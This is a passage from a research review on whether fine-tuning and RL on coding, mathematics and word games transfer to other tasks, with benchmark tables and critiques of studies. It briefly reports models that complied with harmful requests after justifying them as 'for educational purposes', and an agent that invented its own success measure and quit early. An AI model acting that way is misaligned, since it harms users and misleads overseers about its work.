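| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 |

With tools, both trained models scored far higher than their starting models on a task that differs from issue fixing. The larger starting model got 64.1% right when the file was in its prompt, so it could evidently write most of these methods but had trouble using the tools. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached about the same score, 63.5%. Training appears to have taught the models to work as agents, which is useful to anyone who wants an agent, but it did not make them much better at writing code.

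Some of the original SWE-bench gains probably also came from the models learning to use the tools. A starting score of 1.8% or 7.0% is a poor measure of programming ability if the model can hardly operate the harness. Equal practice addresses the same problem for multiple-choice tests. Researchers could briefly train the starting model to use the same tools on tasks that involve no programming, then measure how much of the 13 to 33 point gain remains.

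A large gain on SWE-bench therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at writing, completing or repairing code when it has no tools, but the study doesn't establish that nothing transfers. Its evidence comes from models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which are small by late 2026 standards. The larger version of SWE-agent-LM kept to the required format where the smaller one failed, so this kind of training may harm larger models less.

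### Agents that improved on unpractised tasks

An early counterexample is SWE-RL, which Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published in 2025. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by RL on issue fixing alone, rewarding each proposed fix for its similarity to the developers' own fix. They reported better results on five other kinds of task, including writing functions, mathematics and general knowledge, while a version trained by SFT got worse on average. Their model received the relevant code in its prompt and answered without tools, so its training procedure was closer to that of the other tests. The type of training may matter too. DeepSWE-Preview, the only model in the Django study with more improvements than declines, was also trained by RL, but it adds only a little support because its starting model differed from those of the other six.

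More recently, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports gains on all six agent benchmarks tested after RL on programming tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type as SWE-bench, the trained model solved 35 more tasks than its starting model (a gain of 4.7 points). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of varied jobs in a command-line terminal, it solved 13 more (14.6 points). On two newer versions of Terminal-Bench, the number of solved tasks rose from one to eight and from zero to five.

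Four of the six benchmarks came out after the training data was collected, so their tasks can't have leaked into it. The combined improvement on these four was statistically significant (p = 0.004), although the test accounts for the limited number of tasks but not for variation between training runs. The study also partly addressed the problem of familiar tools, since two of the benchmarks used harnesses that were absent from training. The model gained more than 14 points on each. One of these, SWE-Marathon, consists of programming jobs that take hours, unlike anything in the training, but the gain there amounts to only four tasks.

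These results are compatible with the Django study. RL on agent tasks improved performance on other agent tasks, including some in unfamiliar harnesses, but all six benchmarks involve programming over many steps. None of them tests whether the model also became better at writing a method in a single response.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, trained agents on tasks other than issue fixing. They created artificial exercises for steps that different programming jobs share, such as locating a function in a codebase or tracing which pieces of code depend on which. This training raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 25.4 points, which is within the range of gains in the Django study. It also added 7.9 points on SWT-Bench Verified, where a model writes tests that expose a bug, and 5.1 on Commit-0 Lite, where it builds a software library from a specification. Since exercises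 in finding code raised the SWE-bench score this much, the ability to navigate a project must be a large part of what SWE-bench measures in such models. That ability is useful in many programming jobs, but the smaller gains on the other two benchmarks suggest that they depend more on other things.

### From terminals to office work

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, looked for transfer beyond programming. They recorded a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working in a terminal on tasks from 25 professional fields, and trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate 2,852 of these recordings. The recordings are long, with an average of 53 exchanges between the model and the terminal. Accuracy rose on all 12 benchmarks, of which these are a selection:

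| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before, % | After, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | jobs in a terminal | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| AutomationBench | office automation | 5.5 | 17.2 |
| VitaBench | services in several everyday settings | 20.5 | 31.8 |
| τ²-bench Retail | customer service | 84.9 | 87.5 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 96.9 | 98.9 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 86.7 | 93.3 |

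The mathematics results show little more than that the training did no damage, since the gain on AIME 2025 is two questions out of 30 and MATH-500 had almost no room for improvement. AutomationBench and VitaBench are more informative because their content has little to do with terminals, and the gains there are nearly as large as on the terminal tasks.

One case study in the paper suggests what transferred from training to other tasks. Each model had up to 12 hours to improve a program that merges three-dimensional scans taken from different viewpoints. The starting model created its own measure of success, scored well on it and stopped after 12 minutes. The trained model kept working, found that a result can agree with one viewpoint and still be missing surfaces elsewhere, and revised its method. Its final score on a hidden test was 27% higher.

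A habit of persisting and checking results would help with almost any long task that involves tools, including office automation. Improvement across such tasks would count as broad transfer in content, though the procedure of acting, reading the result and acting again stays the same. The gain may also be elicitation, meaning that training drew out abilities the model already had. On AutomationBench, the starting model completed 5.5% of tasks but scored 26.4% with partial credit, so it could already do parts of them. Zou and colleagues could test this explanation by instructing the starting model to keep checking and revising until its time runs out. Imitating a stronger teacher model may also improve more than persistence.

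### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has become unreliable for the strongest models, even as a measure of issue fixing. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it.

The first is faulty tests. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct fixes that didn't match some detail of the original fix. One test, for example, imports a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working fix with any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't described in the issue. One issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the developers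 had fixed three faults at once and the tests cover all three.

Because the audit concentrated on tasks that models often failed, the rate for the whole benchmark must be lower. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time (80.9%), so better programming could have raised scores very little.

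The second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some original fixes, and Gemini produced the fix for one Django task from the task's ID alone. The published examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many or how much this raised the scores.

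Neither flaw undermines the Django study much. Its SWE-bench scores were at most 42%, far below the level where faulty tests limit progress. The starting models would also have seen any fixes leaked into the pretraining data. Those fixes could still have contributed to the gains, because a model that has learned to use the tools can apply a fix it remembers. The study's own tasks have a similar weakness, since they come from the same public code and any of the models may remember parts of it.

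In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### Uneven success within one job

A single programming score also obscures how widely the best agents' success varies across tasks at one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks for the company's researchers without human help. For August to mid-October, the estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

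These figures don't isolate the effect of training, and the tasks may differ in difficulty. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose for both lengths of longer task that OpenAI compared, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. But EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If people learn what agents are good at and choose tasks accordingly, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

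A team that wants an agent for serving code would therefore learn little from either the 46% or a SWE-bench score. For narrow uses like this, Shibaev and colleagues recommend testing the model on the team's own work and having the people who will use it judge the results.

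## Models trained on mathematics and tested in other fields

Developers who train models on mathematics often hope that the models will learn to reason carefully about other subjects too, such as contracts or diagnoses. Two research groups tested this in 2025 and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that RL on mathematics generalizes well, while the other found that the gains from RL are unreliable outside the trained field.

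Both groups combined an observational study with an interventional one. In an observational study, researchers compare models that other people have released. They can compare many models this way because they don't have to train them, but the models differ in their starting points, data and length of training, and any of these may explain a difference in scores. In an interventional study, researchers train the models themselves, changing one thing and keeping the rest as constant as they can.

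### A survey of released models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 released models on twelve benchmarks, four in each of three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical exams), and "non-reasoning" tasks such as following instructions. They measured how far gains in mathematics carried over with a transferability index:

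TI = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The relative gain on a benchmark is the change in score divided by the old score. If a model improved in mathematics, an index above zero means it also improved in the other group, and an index of 100 means it improved by the same proportion in both.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, a small RL-trained model, has the highest non-reasoning index in the survey, 104.5. In mathematics, its score rose from 27.4% to 60.1% on MATH500 and from 6.6% to 11.9% on OlympiadBench, an average relative gain of about 100%. This average leaves out both AIME tests, where the model started at zero and a relative gain is undefined, and the reported index matches a calculation without them. On the non-reasoning tasks, its score rose from 0.3% to 1.3% on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, and from 1.1% to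 2.1% on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up facts. These are relative gains of 333% and 91%, and small losses on the other two tests bring the average to about 104%. The index suggests complete transfer, but it comes from one-point rises on two tests that the model still fails almost entirely.

On non-reasoning tasks, the index was negative for all nine SFT models in the comparison and positive for five of the six RL models. On other reasoning tasks, it was positive for every model except one SFT model.

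The survey doesn't show that the training method caused this difference, because all six RL models started from base models and seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned ones. Instruction-tuned models already follow instructions better than base models, so their scores can fall further. OpenThinker2-7B, trained by SFT from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 80.0% to 47.7% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. SimpleRL-7B, trained by RL from the base version, rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. Their non-reasoning indices are −34.6 and +11.4, but their final IFEval scores are about the same.

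### The same mathematics, different training

For their interventional study, Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Two copies learned by SFT from correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One copy's solutions came from that model's "thinking" mode, in which it explores at length before answering, and the other's came from its non-thinking mode. The third copy learned by RL, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

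| Group | Benchmark | Before | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| | MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
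| | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| | HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| | IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| | HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on all twelve tests, which is better evidence of transfer than its index scores. Its non-reasoning index is 29.3 but would be about 5 without CoQA. On other reasoning tasks, the published index is 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with thinking, but the scores in the table give 83.9 and 85.7, so RL has no advantage on this measure. Both recalculated values come mostly from ACPBench. The starting model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, which is probably worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test, so much of the gain may come from learning to give a usable answer. The 10.9-point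 gain in programming is more convincing evidence of transfer.

The losses after SFT may also come more from how the models answer than from what they know. Huan and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, the finished model Alibaba built from the same base, with and without thinking. It scored 90.5% on IFEval without thinking and 42.9% with it. On HaluEval, it scored 70.7% without thinking and 5.5% with it. Both modes use the same weights, so forgetting can't explain the gap. The thinking scores are close to those of the copy trained on thinking solutions. The difference between modes doesn't explain why the non-thinking copy scored just as badly on both tests, but that copy may have learned to write out a worked solution where the test expected a short reply.

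### Drift inside the models

To find out why RL did less damage, Huan and colleagues measured how much each kind of training had changed the model. They recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes at each layer) before and after training, reduced them to their two main directions of variation, and calculated how far the average over all layers had moved. On mathematics questions, the average moved 8.5 units after RL, 19.2 after SFT with thinking and 21.4 after SFT without it.

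But drift is a poor predictor of lost performance. On the non-reasoning tests, average drift was 36.9 units after RL and 38.2 after SFT with thinking, yet RL raised the average score by 7.5 points and SFT lowered it by 24.5. Alibaba's finished model, in non-thinking mode, had drifted much further (129.8 units) and scored higher than any of them.

Word choice also changed less after RL than after SFT. KL divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities differ. On IFEval, the divergence from the starting model was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model without thinking. The researchers also ranked each token that a trained model wrote by its likelihood under the starting model. The average shift in rank was 0.98 after RL and 10.6 after the same SFT.

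In one example, the prompt asked the model to repeat the request word for word and then write a resignation email. The RL model did both. The SFT model planned a polite email with a leaving date and a word of thanks, then went over the instructions repeatedly for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email. Evidently it could still work out what such an email should contain, but it had acquired a habit of deliberating that interfered with the task.

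### RL in one field at a time

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied RL alone, comparing 18 released RL-trained models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the fields each model had trained on and fell 3.19 points elsewhere.

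Neither average describes a typical model. Eight of the 18 scored lower even in their own field, so they had no gain to transfer. Two versions of one model, Absolute Zero Reasoner, gained 25 and 30 points in their own field, and without them the average gain disappears. The average loss in other fields comes from three models that each fell by 23 to 28 points, while the other 15 gained about 1.3 points on average.

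Some of the scores are also too low to measure knowledge. The score of Fino1-8B, a model trained on finance, fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Guessing would get about a third right, so the marking program must have rejected most answers from both versions.

The interventional study is more informative. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by RL, each on 40,000 problems from one field, with the same settings. Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and improved programming scores, but lowered scores on knowledge-intensive tasks. Across the two untrained fields combined, scores fell by 1.8 points. Training on programming also lowered scores on knowledge-intensive tasks. The gap between trained and untrained fields widened during training, then levelled off.

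The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems got worse in its own field and better at mathematics. The researchers suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills needed for structured problems, though this wouldn't explain the loss in the trained field. A more mundane possibility is that RL on any subject taught this model to finish sooner, because it writes long solutions and RL cut them off at 8,192 tokens. Comparing the lengths of its mathematics answers before and after training would help test this.

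### Why the two studies sound opposed

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Huan and colleagues emphasise that RL does better than SFT, while Hu and colleagues ask whether RL does better than no further training. RL can easily do better than SFT without improving on the original model.

The starting models also matter. Qwen3-14B-Base had no instruction tuning, so RL could raise its scores in many fields just by teaching it to work step by step and give a clear answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned this by imitating DeepSeek-R1. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematical training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 elsewhere. For the question of transfer, the 1.4-point gain is a different outcome from the earlier loss of 1.8, but Hu and colleagues treat the two results as the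 same because in both cases the gain in mathematics exceeded the change elsewhere by about 5 points.

The fields tested in the two studies overlap only partly. Both studies found that RL training on mathematics helped with programming. Hu and colleagues found losses in subjects such as law, finance and medicine, which the other study hardly tested. Its few results there were mixed. The RL-trained Qwen3 model gained 2.6 points on HeadQA, but SimpleRL-7B fell from 38.4% to 34.1% on HeadQA and from 37.5% to 29.3% on GPQA-Diamond. SimpleRL-7B's index for other reasoning was still +10, because its programming score had nearly doubled from a low base. Hu and colleagues average changes in percentage points and give more weight to benchmarks with more questions, so a large relative gain from a very low score adds little to their average.

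These differences could account for most of the disagreement, but no experiment separates their effects. The simplest check would be to test the RL-trained Qwen3 model on the law, finance and medical benchmarks. The results so far are consistent with the conclusion in the 2026 conference abstract of *Breaking Barriers* that gains "generalize inconsistently", but they don't support the stronger claim that RL gains never transfer to other fields.

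### Card games and street directions

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, which used two tasks whose rules are easy to change. In a card game, the model must combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". In both tests, the prompt stated the new rule.

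The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute. Each task had a text version and an image version. They also changed the tasks' appearance while keeping the rules, by switching from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities. The table gives success rates in percent, except that the navigation scores under changed rules are for single steps.

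| Change | Task | Before | More SFT | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| | Cards, pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| | Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| | Navigation, pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Appearance | Cards, pictures | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| | Navigation, pictures | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

In all six comparisons, RL raised the score and SFT lowered it. The navigation figures in the last row are consistent with a test of only 18 routes. If so, the model completed just one fewer route after SFT, but the rise after RL is too large to explain by chance.

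The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model kept answering with compass directions. Every training example had used them, so the model could fit the examples perfectly without using the rule in the prompt. A loss of the ability to navigate can't explain the fall, because the new task uses the same streets and random guessing among a few directions would score higher. RL also trained on a single rule, but it mostly reinforces what the model already does, and the starting model was already using the rule.

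RL failed completely here without the initial SFT, because the model's rambling answers earned no usable rewards. It also couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT. In the text card game, much of the benefit depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback. With ten rounds of checking, RL added 6.0 points under the new rule, but with one round it added only 0.5.

### What different SFT data can do

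If SFT models fail to generalize because they learn a fixed rule, varied training data should fix the problem. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of the failure to training on one fixed instruction template. When they varied the instructions and included worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL on their benchmarks, including on problems harder than those in training.

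Training length matters for mathematical SFT. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model as Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base, on solutions from the same larger model. After one pass through about 20,000 examples, they too found large gains in mathematics and weak or negative transfer to other fields. When they continued for eight passes, scores in several other fields fell at first, then rose above their starting level. Responses became much longer as scores fell and shorter again as scores recovered.

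These are their final scores with different training data, in percent:

| SFT data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Human-written solutions, uneven quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B's solutions, without its thinking | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| The same solutions with thinking | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
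| Countdown puzzles with thinking | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 9 points, even though the puzzle can't teach a model any chemistry. Ren and colleagues think the model learned procedures such as checking and backtracking. This is far transfer in content and probably also elicitation, since the model must already have had the scientific knowledge. Elicitation would also explain why the benefit depended on the starting model. When trained on full mathematical solutions, a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gained little or got worse, and it seemed to copy the length of the reasoning without making it useful.

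Some of the habits that carried over were undesirable. Models trained on long reasoning complied with harmful requests more often, typically after using phrases like "for educational purposes" to justify doing so.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that the usual comparison gives SFT too little data. In their RL runs, Qwen2.5-7B made eight attempts per problem, while the SFT version saw one correct solution per problem and transferred less well. SFT nearly matched RL when it was given as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total, made it transfer as well as RL, perhaps because wrong attempts still contain useful steps. The best mixture, with 90% of the attempts from an RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, beat RL.

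The best SFT model learned mainly by copying a model already trained with RL, so its results show that imitation can pass on what RL produced, but not that SFT could have replaced RL. Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include rarer solution methods. Models trained on more attempts used those methods more often on general tests, but this is a correlation, and the extra data may have helped in other ways.

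Answer format also complicates their measure of generalization. RL on mathematics raised the average over twelve general tests from 33.8% to 43.8%, and three tests account for about 8 of those 10 points. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. The starting model did no better than guessing on that test, and the version trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored only 1.1%. Such low scores suggest that the models failed to give usable answers more than that they lacked knowledge.

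### Forgetting less and gaining more

A comparison between SFT and RL can't show positive transfer unless it includes the starting model's score. On IFEval, Huan and colleagues found that RL scored 27.7 points higher than SFT with thinking, but RL had raised the starting model's score by only 0.8 points, while SFT had lowered it by 26.9. Across all four non-reasoning tests, about three quarters of the gap came from SFT's losses. Chu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the text version of navigation, where RL gained 11 points and SFT lost almost 80.

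*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that RL causes less forgetting mainly because it trains on-policy, on answers the model itself has just written. The model was already likely to give these answers, so learning from them tends to change it less than imitating another model does. Two other possible causes, the way RL calculates advantages and the penalty for drifting from a reference model, mattered less in the experiments. Sampling new answers only at the start of each pass through the data, rather than at every step, also reduced forgetting.

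The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* names on-policy training, whether RL or supervised, as the key mechanism of transfer, rather than RL itself. On-policy training can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues got broad gains from another model's solutions, which are off-policy, once they had trained for long enough. In a comparison with GRPO that used the same problems and number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, although the two methods did not use equal compute and only SFT had a stronger model to copy. On-policy data may therefore be a good way to protect old abilities without being necessary for gaining new ones. It doesn't guarantee that protection, since RL with verifiable rewards can erode general abilities too, and *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) proposes replaying general material during RL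 to address this.

"Forgetting" may be the wrong word for many of the losses. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, programming scores fell and then recovered while the model trained only on mathematics. Mathematical solutions are unlikely to have retaught it programming, so most of that ability must have survived. Researchers could check other apparent losses by giving the trained model a few examples of the old task. If the score returns almost at once, the training changed how the model answers. If it returns only after long retraining, the model has probably lost some of the ability.

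## Training on the outcomes of games and other interactions

A program can grade a mathematics problem because the problem has a known answer. The individual messages in a negotiation have no answer key, but the final outcome can be judged. Several groups now train models on such outcomes, mostly in games, because a program can enforce the rules, determine the result and run as many rounds as the training needs. Winning at word games is of little use in itself, so these studies also test whether the training improves performance on other tasks.

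### From a finished game to a training signal

In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) had language models play Taboo, a cooperative word game. One player describes a target word without using it or a few related words, and the other gets three guesses. A program gives the players their instructions, passes messages between them and checks each one. Clues must begin with "CLUE:" and guesses with "GUESS:". If a player breaks the format or uses a forbidden word, the program aborts the game.

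In one game the target word was "ordinary". The first clue, "Something that is usual or expected", led to the guess "Norm". The second, "Not fancy or special", led to the right answer. In RL, a win on guess n earns a reward of 1/n, so this game would earn 0.5. Lost and aborted games earn nothing.

With GRPO, the model plays the same round eight times. Suppose it wins once on the first guess, twice on the second and once on the third, and loses four times. The advantage is then about +0.61 for a win on the second guess and about −0.86 for a loss.

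That one number applies to everything the model wrote during the game. If the model was the guesser in the example, training makes both "Norm" and "Ordinary" more likely, although only one was right. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Over many games the errors partly cancel, because bad moves appear more often in lost games than in won ones. But the signal for any single move is weak, and it weakens as games get longer.

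### Trained games, new games and other tests

Playpen, the training environment that Horst and colleagues built, has seven training games. They are Taboo, three versions of Wordle (guessing a five-letter word), a drawing game and a matching game that both use grids of letters, and a game about keeping track of what one has already told someone. The researchers tested the trained models at three distances from this material:

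- new rounds of the seven training games
- seven new games, including Codenames (linking words with one-word clues), a text adventure and three games about exploring a map
- tests that aren't games, such as MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks

The researchers compared three methods of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For SFT, the model imitated about 7,000 examples from successful games that other models had played. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same situation and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers paired whole games in one version and single turns in another. For the single-turn version, they had to assume that every turn in a successful game was good. For GRPO, the model played the games itself, with GPT-4o-mini as its partner when a game needed two players.

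| Training | Trained games | New games | General questions | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.39 | 24.58 | 41.86 | 76.88 |
| SFT | 40.11 | 22.53 | 29.95 | 67.25 |
| SFT, then DPO on whole games | 32.33 | 19.50 | 26.57 | 68.39 |
| SFT, then DPO on single turns | 33.29 | 20.96 | 28.97 | 70.76 |
| GRPO | 24.89 | 33.92 | 41.52 | 76.67 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.30 | 31.81 | 42.82 | 75.77 |

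SFT doubled the model's score on the trained games but made it slightly worse at new games and much worse at general questions. GRPO improved the score on the trained games less, but it raised the score on new games by 9.34 points and left scores on the other tests almost unchanged. Horst and colleagues conclude that only GRPO led the model to learn from the games in a way that generalizes, a stronger claim than the detailed results support.

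### Playing by the rules and playing well

The game score is the share of games the model played validly, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. On the new games, the starting model played 54.53% of games validly with a quality of 45.08, for a score of 24.58. After GRPO, it played 67.38% validly with a quality of 50.34, for a score of 33.92. Valid play rose by 24% in relative terms and quality by 12%, so about two thirds of the gain comes from more valid play. The two parts aren't fully independent, because quality counts only the valid games, and a model that starts finishing harder games may lower its average.

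Most of the increase in valid play comes from a single game, in which the model explores a map and must draw what it has seen in a strict data format. The share of valid games there rose from 20% to about 78%. This is unlikely to be chance, because GRPO after SFT produced a similar jump, from 17% to 81%. DPO on whole games also raised the share to 60%, even though it lowered the overall score on new games, so the problem seems fairly easy to fix. Without this game, the gain from GRPO on new games would be only about 3 points. That estimate is rough, since the game-by-game figures in the paper imply an overall gain of about 6.4 points rather than 9.3.

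The text adventure results are better evidence of useful learning. Valid play rose from 36% to 56% and quality from 34 to 45. The starting model often failed new games by running out of turns, for example by walking in circles, and this happened less after GRPO. Learning to waste fewer turns in an unfamiliar game could help with other tasks. However, the model's score on IFEval, a test of general instruction-following, stayed the same.

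The gain on the trained games is even less reliable. In one version of Wordle, the starting model finished two valid games, apparently out of 30, with an average quality of 50. After GRPO it finished one, with a quality of 100. The overall score gives every type of game equal weight, so this one Wordle game accounts for nearly all of the 5.5-point gain. If quality on that version had stayed at 50, the score would have risen from 19.39 to only about 20.1. It is therefore hard to attribute the improvement on new games to skill carried over from the trained games. GRPO seems mainly to have changed how the model behaves during a game.

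The model may have learned so little about the trained games partly because training and testing differed. It played both roles in the tests, but in training GPT-4o-mini played one of them. In the game about shared information, the reward also left out the questions that determine most of the test score. When the researchers applied GRPO after SFT, the model's quality in that game fell from 97 to 21.

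### What happened under SFT

The drop on general questions after SFT is an average of a large fall and a smaller rise. The MMLU-Pro score fell from 43.35% to 13.16%, while the BBH score rose from 40.37% to 46.75%. In a variant of the experiment, the model first practised on short formatting exercises, and its MMLU-Pro score fell to 1.70%. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so that model must have been failing to give usable answers. The main SFT model probably had some of the same trouble, so it may have kept much of the knowledge that MMLU-Pro tests.

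SFT also worked better on a larger model. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it raised the score on new games from 47.37 to 54.40, mostly through better play. Quality rose from 57.57 to 63.57 and valid play from 82.29% to 85.57%. The MMLU-Pro score again fell sharply, from 60.37% to 25.90%. Horst and colleagues lacked the resources to run GRPO at this size, so it is unknown whether it would have done better than SFT there. But the result shows that SFT on games can improve play in games the model hasn't practised.

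SFT and GRPO also used data from different sources. In SFT, the model copied games played by many other models, while in GRPO it learned from its own games with a stronger partner. As the previous section explained, training a model on its own output tends to disturb its other abilities less. Fine-tuning the 8B model on the successful games from the GRPO run would help separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

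### Valid play first, better play later

In their August 2026 Playpen study, *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha used only SFT and tracked the two parts of the score separately. They first trained Qwen3.5-2B to imitate complete successful games, then trained it on single turns from those games, with slightly more weight on short, clean replies. For the final version, they went back to the first-stage model and trained it on a sample of the single turns plus a small amount of new material, including 1,000 turns that a larger model had graded and 100 exercises in correcting a badly formatted reply.

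| Stage | Valid games, % | Quality | Game score | Tests that aren't games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 28.57 | 41.70 | 11.91 | 44.02 |
| Whole games | 85.60 | 53.46 | 45.76 | 39.74 |
| Single turns | 83.77 | 63.65 | 53.32 | 41.61 |
| Final version | 83.30 | 68.57 | 57.12 | 42.68 |

Imitating whole games mainly taught the model to play validly. Training on single turns improved the quality of its play but left valid play almost unchanged. This is consistent with the credit assignment problem, since whole games provide little information about which moves mattered.

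These scores come from the public validation set, which Huq and Madhyastha used while developing the model. The organisers of a public competition then tested the final version on held-out games. Its score rose by 32.85 points on familiar types of game and by 6.53 on unfamiliar ones, but fell by 1.94 on non-game tests. So about a fifth of the gain carried over to unfamiliar games. The published results don't show how much of the 6.53 points came from playing validly and how much from playing well, which matters a great deal because the model initially failed to play most games validly.

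Differences of a few points between versions may not be reliable, because each version was trained only once. Huq and Madhyastha's weighted version had a game score of 53.32, and the version that gave all the single turns equal weight scored 46.18. Most of the weights were either 0.85 or 1.00, and such a small change in weighting would not usually have so large an effect, so part of the difference may be variation between runs. The extra material in the final version added 2.41 points over a matched control, which could also be variation between runs.

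### Self-play that raised mathematics scores

The transfer in Playpen is from one game to another. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported transfer from games to mathematics and science. They trained models on noughts and crosses, a simple trading game and Kuhn poker, which has three cards. In each game the same model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. A win earned +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

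The two sides often have unequal chances. In noughts and crosses, for example, moving first helps. The researchers therefore kept a running average b of the results for each role in each game and subtracted it from each result R to get the advantage, A = R − b. If the first player averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts as +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

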